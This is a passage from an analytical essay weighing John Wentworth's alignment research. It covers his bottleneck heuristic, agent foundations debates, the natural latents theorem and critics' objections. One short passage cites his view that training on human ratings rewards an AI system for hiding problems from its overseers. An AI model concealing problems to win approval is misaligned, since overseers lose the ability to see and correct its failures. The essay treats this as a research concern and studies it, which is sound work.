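His other piece of evidence is better because it comes with a prediction. People who start from different agendas should run into a robust bottleneck as they make progress. Wentworth says that by early 2022, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI had both come to work on roughly the same problem as he had. He calls it abstraction or "ontology identification", which means working out how an AI's internal concepts correspond to things in the world that people recognise.

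Christiano reached the problem more independently of Wentworth than Garrabrant did, so his case is stronger evidence. Christiano started from the question of how to train AI systems, whereas Garrabrant worked at MIRI, whose research Wentworth already knew well. All three also took part in discussions on the same forums, so they may have picked up the problem from one another. Wentworth doesn't say how many researchers made progress without arriving at abstraction, and the claim that the three problems are the same is his own judgment.

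In the 2022 update to *The Plan*, he extended the claim to interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks. He thought they were approaching the same problem through experiments, and gave a 40% chance that within one to two years the whole field would work mainly on decoding the internal language of neural networks. His later remarks suggest that the convergence was far from complete. In the 2025 update, he says that most work called interpretability is "not particularly relevant" to the half of his programme that looks for natural concepts inside trained networks.

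### How hard is the problem?

One reader who admired *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* still found it "a bit vague" and wanted a more general formulation with more examples. This criticism seems fair, since Wentworth doesn't say how to list plans, how to tell whether two of them are really different, or how to weigh a likely plan against an unlikely one. Another commenter proposed making plans from many different predictive models, breaking each plan into landmarks, and looking for where the landmarks cluster. That is a reasonable reading of the post, but the result would depend on the initial choice of models.

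A more serious problem is that the heuristic ranks subproblems by how many plans they block, without accounting for the chance of solving them. Suppose one subproblem blocks 90% of plans and a researcher has a 2% chance of solving it, while another blocks 20% of plans and the researcher has a 25% chance. Multiplying each subproblem's two percentages gives 1.8% for the first and 5% for the second. If the plans are equally promising, the less robust bottleneck is the better choice.

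Wentworth says that it is "usually not very costly" to work on robust bottlenecks. This is plausible for a student choosing a degree, but developing a theory of abstraction takes a lot of work. When he began, he privately expected his programme to take about eight years, with three for the core concepts and five to make them work in practice. One LessWrong commenter argued that he should be less optimistic, because MIRI had spent a decade on a similar aim without much progress. The commenter didn't think he should be much less optimistic, since only about four publicly visible MIRI researchers had worked on the problem at a time.

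### Three trainees and a tree

In the summer of 2022, before Wentworth had published the heuristic, three people he was training in MATS, a programme for new alignment researchers, tried something very like it. *How (not) to choose a research project* (Garrett, Chu and Johannes, 2022) describes their method. Each of them separately drew a tree, with "Alignment" at the top of a whiteboard and arrows down to the problems that make it hard. Under each of those they put the problems that someone would have to solve first, and so on. Then they merged the trees and looked for problems that many branches shared.

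One common problem was that nobody knew the True Name of some important concept, such as agency or value. The three therefore decided to look for a general method of finding True Names. Wentworth told them that it was "the best he's heard yet". After reading a book on probability theory and talking to Alex Turner, they concluded that the project was no good. (A coded footnote explains the praise: theirs was among the first projects he had looked at from that group, and the others were even worse.)

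Their next idea was to improve on information theory. They dropped it when Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of how it would solve alignment and they didn't have one. They settled on comparing a language model's weights before and after reinforcement learning, to see what changes when a model becomes more like an agent.

Garrett and colleagues' account is the closest thing there is to a trial of the method. The problem they found may well have been a real bottleneck, but the method gave them no good way to tell whether they were making progress on it. They had planned to test their ideas by asking people to find True Names for toy concepts such as roundness. They concluded that it is better to find a set of very important problems, then work on whichever one somebody has a clever idea for. They also thought they should have looked at where existing research gets stuck before finishing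 their tree. They still saw value in working on shared obstacles, and their advice to beginners includes choosing work that makes other alignment work easier, such as an algorithm that finds the concepts in a neural network and links them to objects in the world.

### Decisions and citations

Wentworth has most clearly influenced what people work on through this kind of training. He claimed in 2022 that his version of MATS saves participants at least three years of working through the same few bad ideas everyone starts with, but he doesn't compare them with people who trained elsewhere. The three trainees did abandon two projects within three weeks, though they credit other people's questions for this at least as much as his teaching.

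Orthogonal, a European nonprofit that Tamsin Leake founded in 2023, is a less direct case. In its announcement, Orthogonal links to *Why Agent Foundations?* and says it hopes to hire people to find useful "true names". But its main project is to write down a formal goal that would lead to a good world if an AI pursued it, and its researchers choose their work by imagining one plausible way to save the world and reasoning backwards. They adopted Wentworth's vocabulary and his concern with exact definitions, but not his advice against committing to a single path. The link also doesn't show that the post changed what Leake founded.

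Some readers report a change in their work. One says that *Why Agent Foundations?* "motivated me to actually go out and do agent foundations", and the reader who found the planning post vague also says it strongly influenced what they choose to work on. These comments are sincere but brief, and readers who weren't influenced by a post rarely write to say so.

About 70 posts and comments link to *Why Agent Foundations?*, counting some that appear on two forums, while 11 link to the planning post, including two of Wentworth's own yearly updates. So the argument from Goodhart's law seems to have spread further than the heuristic. But the 70 include reading lists, vote tallies and Turner's attack on the argument, so the number measures how well known the post is, not how many people it persuaded.

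### Other reasons to do agent foundations

Some people in the field now justify agent foundations research in ways that don't depend on bottlenecks. In an August 2025 LessWrong post, Alex Altair writes that agent foundations fits neither the usual picture of science, in which a theory has to explain observations, nor the usual picture of mathematics, in which theorems needn't reflect anything real. He finds it hard to think of experiments relevant to his work. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and he believes researchers already have the information they need and only need to understand it. He compares the field to the theory of computation, which people could largely work out by thinking once they had the idea of a computing machine.

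The longest reply on LessWrong rejects nearly all of this. Its anonymous author says most elegant mathematics never applies to anything, and people forget this because they only hear about the successes. Humans and current AI models are both somewhat like agents, so a theory of agency should explain something about them. Computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory, in which case the comparison assumes what Altair needs to show.

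Another commenter, aysja, answered that relativity, information theory and Turing machines all came from first-principles thinking, and that most experiments are forgotten too. The critic replied that such theories succeeded because people later checked them against experiments. Wentworth is closer to the critic than to Altair on this point. In the 2025 update to *The Plan*, he says he gets feedback by checking how his mathematics applies to ordinary physical systems.

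Two LessWrong posts from June 2026 that link to *Why Agent Foundations?* try to settle what sort of field agent foundations is. One calls the view that it needs empirical grounding a "meaningless valley of compromise". It argues that either agency has a self-contained theory, as computability does, which needs no experiments, or it has no such theory and experimenters should work on something else. This argument fails to distinguish what a finished theory needs from what people need to find it. Wentworth noticed a hidden assumption in the coherence theorems by thinking about real markets, even though the corrected theorems don't depend on markets. A commenter made the related point that a theory could be valid without experiments and still be useless for alignment if it didn't describe the AI systems people actually have.

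The other post, *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, complains that the field's goal is so distant that no progress makes it feel closer. Immanuel Kant argued that God can be defined in only three ways, none with enough content to support a proof that God exists. The post proposes trying the same with agency by listing every level of abstraction at which it could be defined, then checking whether any definition has enough content to be useful. The author would welcome either a refutation or an unexplored direction. A successful refutation would count against the bottleneck heuristic, because every plan under consideration could need a general theory of agency and looking for one could still be a waste of time. So far the post only outlines such an argument. Its author describes the post as incoherent and in the middle of a major revision, and now thinks the Kantian point was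 the least important of the three in the first version.

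## Is abstraction the bottleneck?

Wentworth's preferred plan ends with a step he calls retargeting the search, which means finding an AI's internal concept of a good goal, then editing the network so that its planning process aims at that concept. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, he argues that this plan and two very different lines of work all need a theory of abstraction.

### Interpretability, agents and philosophy

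Researchers have to know which part of a network carries a concept before they can edit it. They have tried single neurons, directions in the network's activation space, and simple components of its weight matrices. These units tend to be polysemantic, meaning each one responds to several unrelated things. Wentworth thinks this happens because researchers chose units that are easy to measure instead of discovering the ones the network uses, while many people conclude that networks are inherently messy. He compares the researchers' choice to a manager splitting a project between two teams before anyone knows which parts of the work affect each other. A theory of abstraction would also have to cover the concepts themselves, since learning that a unit means "tree" isn't much use without a reliable account of what counts as a tree.

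*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), the most thorough outside review of this research, agrees that interpretability has to connect a network's insides to real things, but argues that the field already does this. Researchers usually understand a network's inputs, so they can trace how the network transforms them and test guesses about what the later parts represent. Wentworth replied that this has worked only for small circuits, such as the ones that detect edges in images. A whole network is also a circuit with inputs people understand, so if understanding the inputs were enough, there would be no problem left to solve. He's right that the method doesn't yet scale, but the missing piece could be better tools for large circuits rather than a general theory.

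In the theory of embedded agents, Wentworth would like a test that finds anything in a low-level physics simulation that copies itself, as a bacterium does. He guesses that 80% of this problem is defining what makes one thing a copy of another, because no daughter cell matches its parent atom for atom. The question about pointing at an apple comes up here too, since someone who plants a tree wants the actual tree to be healthy, not just to believe that it is.

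Wentworth once tried a simple version of this on real data. He searched for a basic kind of probabilistic model inside equations that biologists had fitted to the swimming of *E. coli*. The search was easy to compute, but the answer was extremely unstable because his definition didn't determine a unique model. He concluded that people rely on extra constraints when they see something as an agent, one of which may be that the agent's world model corresponds to things around it. This is better evidence than his other examples because he made a real attempt and it failed. The failure shows that some constraints are missing, but not that a theory of abstraction would supply them.

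Chan and colleagues doubt that a theory of abstraction has to come first. In probability theory, random variables are functions on a sample space, and mathematicians need measure theory to define a sample space rigorously. Yet people can do a lot of useful probability without it. Wentworth answered that he wouldn't expect outsiders to find his claim clear, since people see the need for a theory of abstraction only after trying problems in agent foundations and failing repeatedly. That may be how he came to believe it, but it gives everyone else very little to check.

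His third path is for people who think poor philosophical method is the main obstacle to alignment. Suppose someone says they love an activity that makes them miserable. An AI that learns from their praise will give them more of it, and they won't correct the AI because they haven't noticed the mistake. Wentworth estimates that 60–80% of philosophy consists of finding precise definitions for intuitive concepts, and he counts that as part of understanding abstraction. He imagines a "pragmascope", an instrument that measures which structures in an environment many different minds would treat as things.

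This is the least convincing of the three. The person in the example could have perfect definitions of "love" and "misery" and still be wrong about their own life. Wentworth also admits he can't represent this view very well.

### Default, iteration and delegation

Some plans, such as alignment by default, don't seem to need a theory of abstraction. If many kinds of minds form the same concepts from the same environment, a neural network probably already has concepts close to the things people want, and ordinary training on human ratings might be enough to aim it at them. Wentworth gives this roughly a 10% chance of working. He expects the claim about shared concepts to be right, but he thinks training on ratings will fail because the concept that best predicts people's ratings includes their systematic errors.

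Another plan is to build systems, find problems and fix them, as engineers usually do. Wentworth says this breaks down when nobody notices a problem, and that people who missed a problem ten times will probably miss it the next ten times too. He adds that developers will solve whatever ordinary iteration can solve, so anyone who wants to improve the odds should work on what it can't. This is good advice for choosing a research topic, but it doesn't show that iteration will leave anything fatal unsolved.

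The last plan is to have AI systems do the alignment research. Wentworth compares the people who would direct these systems to a client in a comedy sketch, who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. A better expert wouldn't help this client much. He also thinks the plans get worse when combined, because training on human ratings rewards a system for hiding problems, and hidden problems make both iteration and delegation harder.

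Excluding these plans makes abstraction look like a more robust bottleneck, so it matters whether Wentworth's reasons for excluding them already assume that it is one. His reasons for rejecting the first two don't. Someone could accept everything he says about rating errors and unnoticed failures and still think research on abstraction is a waste of time. But he rejects delegation because people understand alignment too poorly to direct the work, and he thinks studying abstraction is the way to understand it better. A reader who doubts that abstraction is the bottleneck has no reason to accept the second claim, so it would be circular to use this argument to show that abstraction is the bottleneck.

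Alignment by default raises a different difficulty for Wentworth. If the world pushes different minds toward the same concepts, developers could benefit from that without understanding why it happens.

### Natural latents

Wentworth's most developed result on abstraction is in *Natural Latents* (2025), which he wrote with David Lorell. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between the parts with a latent, a variable the agent doesn't observe directly, and their latents may be completely different. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that someone who knew Bob's latent could work out hers.

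They call a latent Λ natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). Once Λ is known, neither part gives any further information about the other.
- **Redundancy:** H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Either part is enough to work out Λ.

Their standard example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Either of two chunks of the gas some distance apart gives a very good estimate of the temperature, so temperature is approximately redundant. Collisions between molecules amplify any uncertainty about their motion until the details are useless for prediction. An observer who knows the temperature can therefore learn almost nothing more about one chunk from the details of the other. This is as true for a superintelligence as for a person, as long as it has some uncertainty about where the molecules started.

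The main theorem is that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent satisfying mediation he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

To prove this, suppose Alice's latent is natural, so she can compute it from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone and get the same answer. Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two computations are independent too. Independent quantities can only be certain to agree if neither varies, so Bob's latent must determine Alice's. For the other direction, suppose Alice's latent is guaranteed to be determined by whatever latent Bob uses. Bob could use X₁ itself, since X₂ gives no further information about X₁ once X₁ is known. X₁ must therefore determine Alice's latent. The same argument applies to X₂, which gives redundancy.

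The result also holds approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, then after seeing the second batch she has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines that majority to within about 0.12 bits.

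The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions and agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. A much more capable AI would often make different predictions than people do, and the guarantee covers only the parts of the world where they agree. A natural latent also doesn't always exist, and an exact one exists only when the two parts share some quantity that always matches and are otherwise independent.

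AI systems now prove major open theorems, but they would have saved Wentworth and Lorell little time, because their proof takes only a paragraph and the hard part was finding the two conditions. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a similar divide in software, with the largest gains expected on work that is easy to check and needs few new ideas. Theorem-proving could still help to test definitions. Wentworth wants to test a definition by showing that it implies the other properties people expect, and an AI could do this quickly for many candidates. But an AI could also prove many theorems about a definition that fails to capture the intended concept, and Wentworth warns that ad hoc definitions are the main way inexperienced theorists go wrong.

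### What the 2023 critics found

Before natural latents, Wentworth's theorems applied only in infinite limits. Nate Soares questioned him at length about his work and found that one of the theorems needed infinitely many variables, so it couldn't explain the concept of a window, because there are only finitely many windows. Soares had independently hoped for a theory like this at MIRI and thought Wentworth's intuitions were good, but he found the technical results "oversold and underwhelming".

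Soares gave an example from Wentworth's work on markets, where Wentworth had argued that a market can turn down a guaranteed gain. Alice refuses a trade that would lose her $1 and gain Bob $3, and Bob then refuses the same trade with their roles reversed. Accepting both would have left each $2 better off. Soares pointed out that capable traders would accept both and settle up between themselves, and Wentworth changed his mind during the conversation.

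Chan and colleagues also objected to the infinite limits. A gear's rotation speed matters to someone standing next to it, but not to anyone in another galaxy, so a theory of what survives at infinite distance would discard it. Wentworth agreed, and later admitted that the finite case had been harder than he expected. In *The Plan − 2024 Update*, he says natural latents "basically solved" the problem of approximation. The 2025 theorem supports his claim, since it works for two variables and bounds the error.

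Their other objections have held up better. One is that the definitions depend on how people divide a system into variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. Knowing where one particle is tells you which side the other is on, so their positions share information. But a physicist could describe the same system by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, which makes the shared information disappear. Wentworth answered that physical influence is local, which gives minds a strong reason to divide the world into patches of nearby things. One reviewer wasn't convinced, because physicists use centres of mass all the time. The 2025 paper assumes that the agents have agreed on a division, so it doesn't settle this.

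They also pointed out that two minds can have the same information in forms that are impractical to translate between. For example, a message encrypted with a good cipher may completely determine the original, yet nobody can feasibly recover it. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that anyone can compute it. Wentworth accepted this criticism in 2023, and *The Plan − 2025 Update* still lists representation among the unsolved problems.

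Finally, Chan and colleagues worried that Wentworth had run no major experiments, although he regards the claim that minds share abstractions as mainly empirical. He replied that he runs experiments to learn what he needs to know, not to produce results he can defend to others. That is reasonable for someone working alone, but it makes the theory's progress hard for others to judge.

### Toy cases and an island

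Readers of the 2025 update raised two further objections. One thought Wentworth was moving too quickly from a few examples to a general theory, and treating a particular object, such as one rigid body, as the same kind of thing as a category, such as "tree". Another compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for a formula for a strong economy, which depends on many separate ideas.

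The worked examples in the 2025 paper lend these critics some support. The temperature of a gas and the bias of a coin or die are simple quantities that leave traces throughout a system, and few everyday concepts are like that. Wentworth says that natural latents can also pick out clusters and divide a circuit into its components. But clusters and circuit components are still far from "love" or "humour", which one of the readers suspects are natural only for minds built like ours. Soares had a similar doubt, because he expected a great many natural abstractions, with the details of each mind determining which ones it uses.

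The other objection is to retargeting the search. A critic argued that a mind's values are spread across all of its habits and principles, so there is no single place to edit in a new goal. The critic imagined editing a person who will spend 50 years on a desert island so that they devote much of that time to one hard problem in number theory. The person would eventually wonder why they were working on it. An edit that stopped them from asking such questions would probably ruin their ability to do mathematics, which depends on asking what is worth pursuing.

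Someone else replied that people can easily plan for goals they don't have. Most people could come up with a plan if asked how they would rob a bank. Minds also solve problems by breaking them into smaller ones, so they must constantly redirect the same planning ability to new goals. The critic accepted this for a ten-minute task but not for a lifetime. After a few hours of looking for a way to make the island case work, the critic became somewhat more optimistic. Wentworth's plan needs the redirection to last a lifetime. If that isn't possible, a theory of abstraction could still help people read a network's concepts, but they would need another way to act on what they read.

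### Forecasts and results

In *The Plan*, published in December 2021, Wentworth gave his programme better than even odds and hoped to have efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions in the first half of 2022. A year later, *The Plan − 2022 Update* reported that this "basically didn't happen". He and Jeffery Andrade had tried and failed to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow simple rules. A more limited calculation on an image-generating network worked well, but he hadn't written it up. He said that theory was going faster than he had expected and practice slower, and that this could be a sign of theory losing touch with reality.

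He also forecast in 2021 that within about five years the field, or at least he, would have a workable paradigm, with agreed questions and tools. That period ends about now. In December 2025 he described natural latents as a major foothold and said his main focus was finding the next one, a search he called "wide open". He still didn't know what general form high-level laws take, or how to fill in realistic low-level detail from a high-level description. He understood even less about how patterns in the world end up inside a trained network. The work has made progress, with one real theorem in four years, but hasn't produced the paradigm he predicted.

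The slow pace may partly reflect how few people do this work. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* puts the total at the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers. A reader of the 2025 update also recalled that Wentworth had estimated a year earlier that he and Lorell would need to be three to four times as productive to feel basically on track. All of this makes his original odds look too high, but abstraction could still be a bottleneck, since a real bottleneck can be very hard to remove.

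Wentworth said in 2021, and again in 2023, that he would change strategy substantially only if advanced AI were about 18–24 months away, the time he would allow for building something from the best understanding available. In 2021 his median estimate was 10–15 years. Redwood Research's post gives a chance of just under 30% that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, which is about two years away. That outcome is still unlikely on this estimate, but likely enough that Wentworth's threshold is no longer a remote concern.

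The 2025 update doesn't give a new timeline. Wentworth writes that if time is short, he and Lorell will have to hand some work to AI systems. But they mostly plan to stay with the foundations "until very late in the game", because people will still have to tell real progress from slop. He doesn't seem to have abandoned that plan in 2026. In *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*, Duleba (2026) describes starting full-time alignment research in January and working with him on natural abstractions, spending most of the time so far studying the background.
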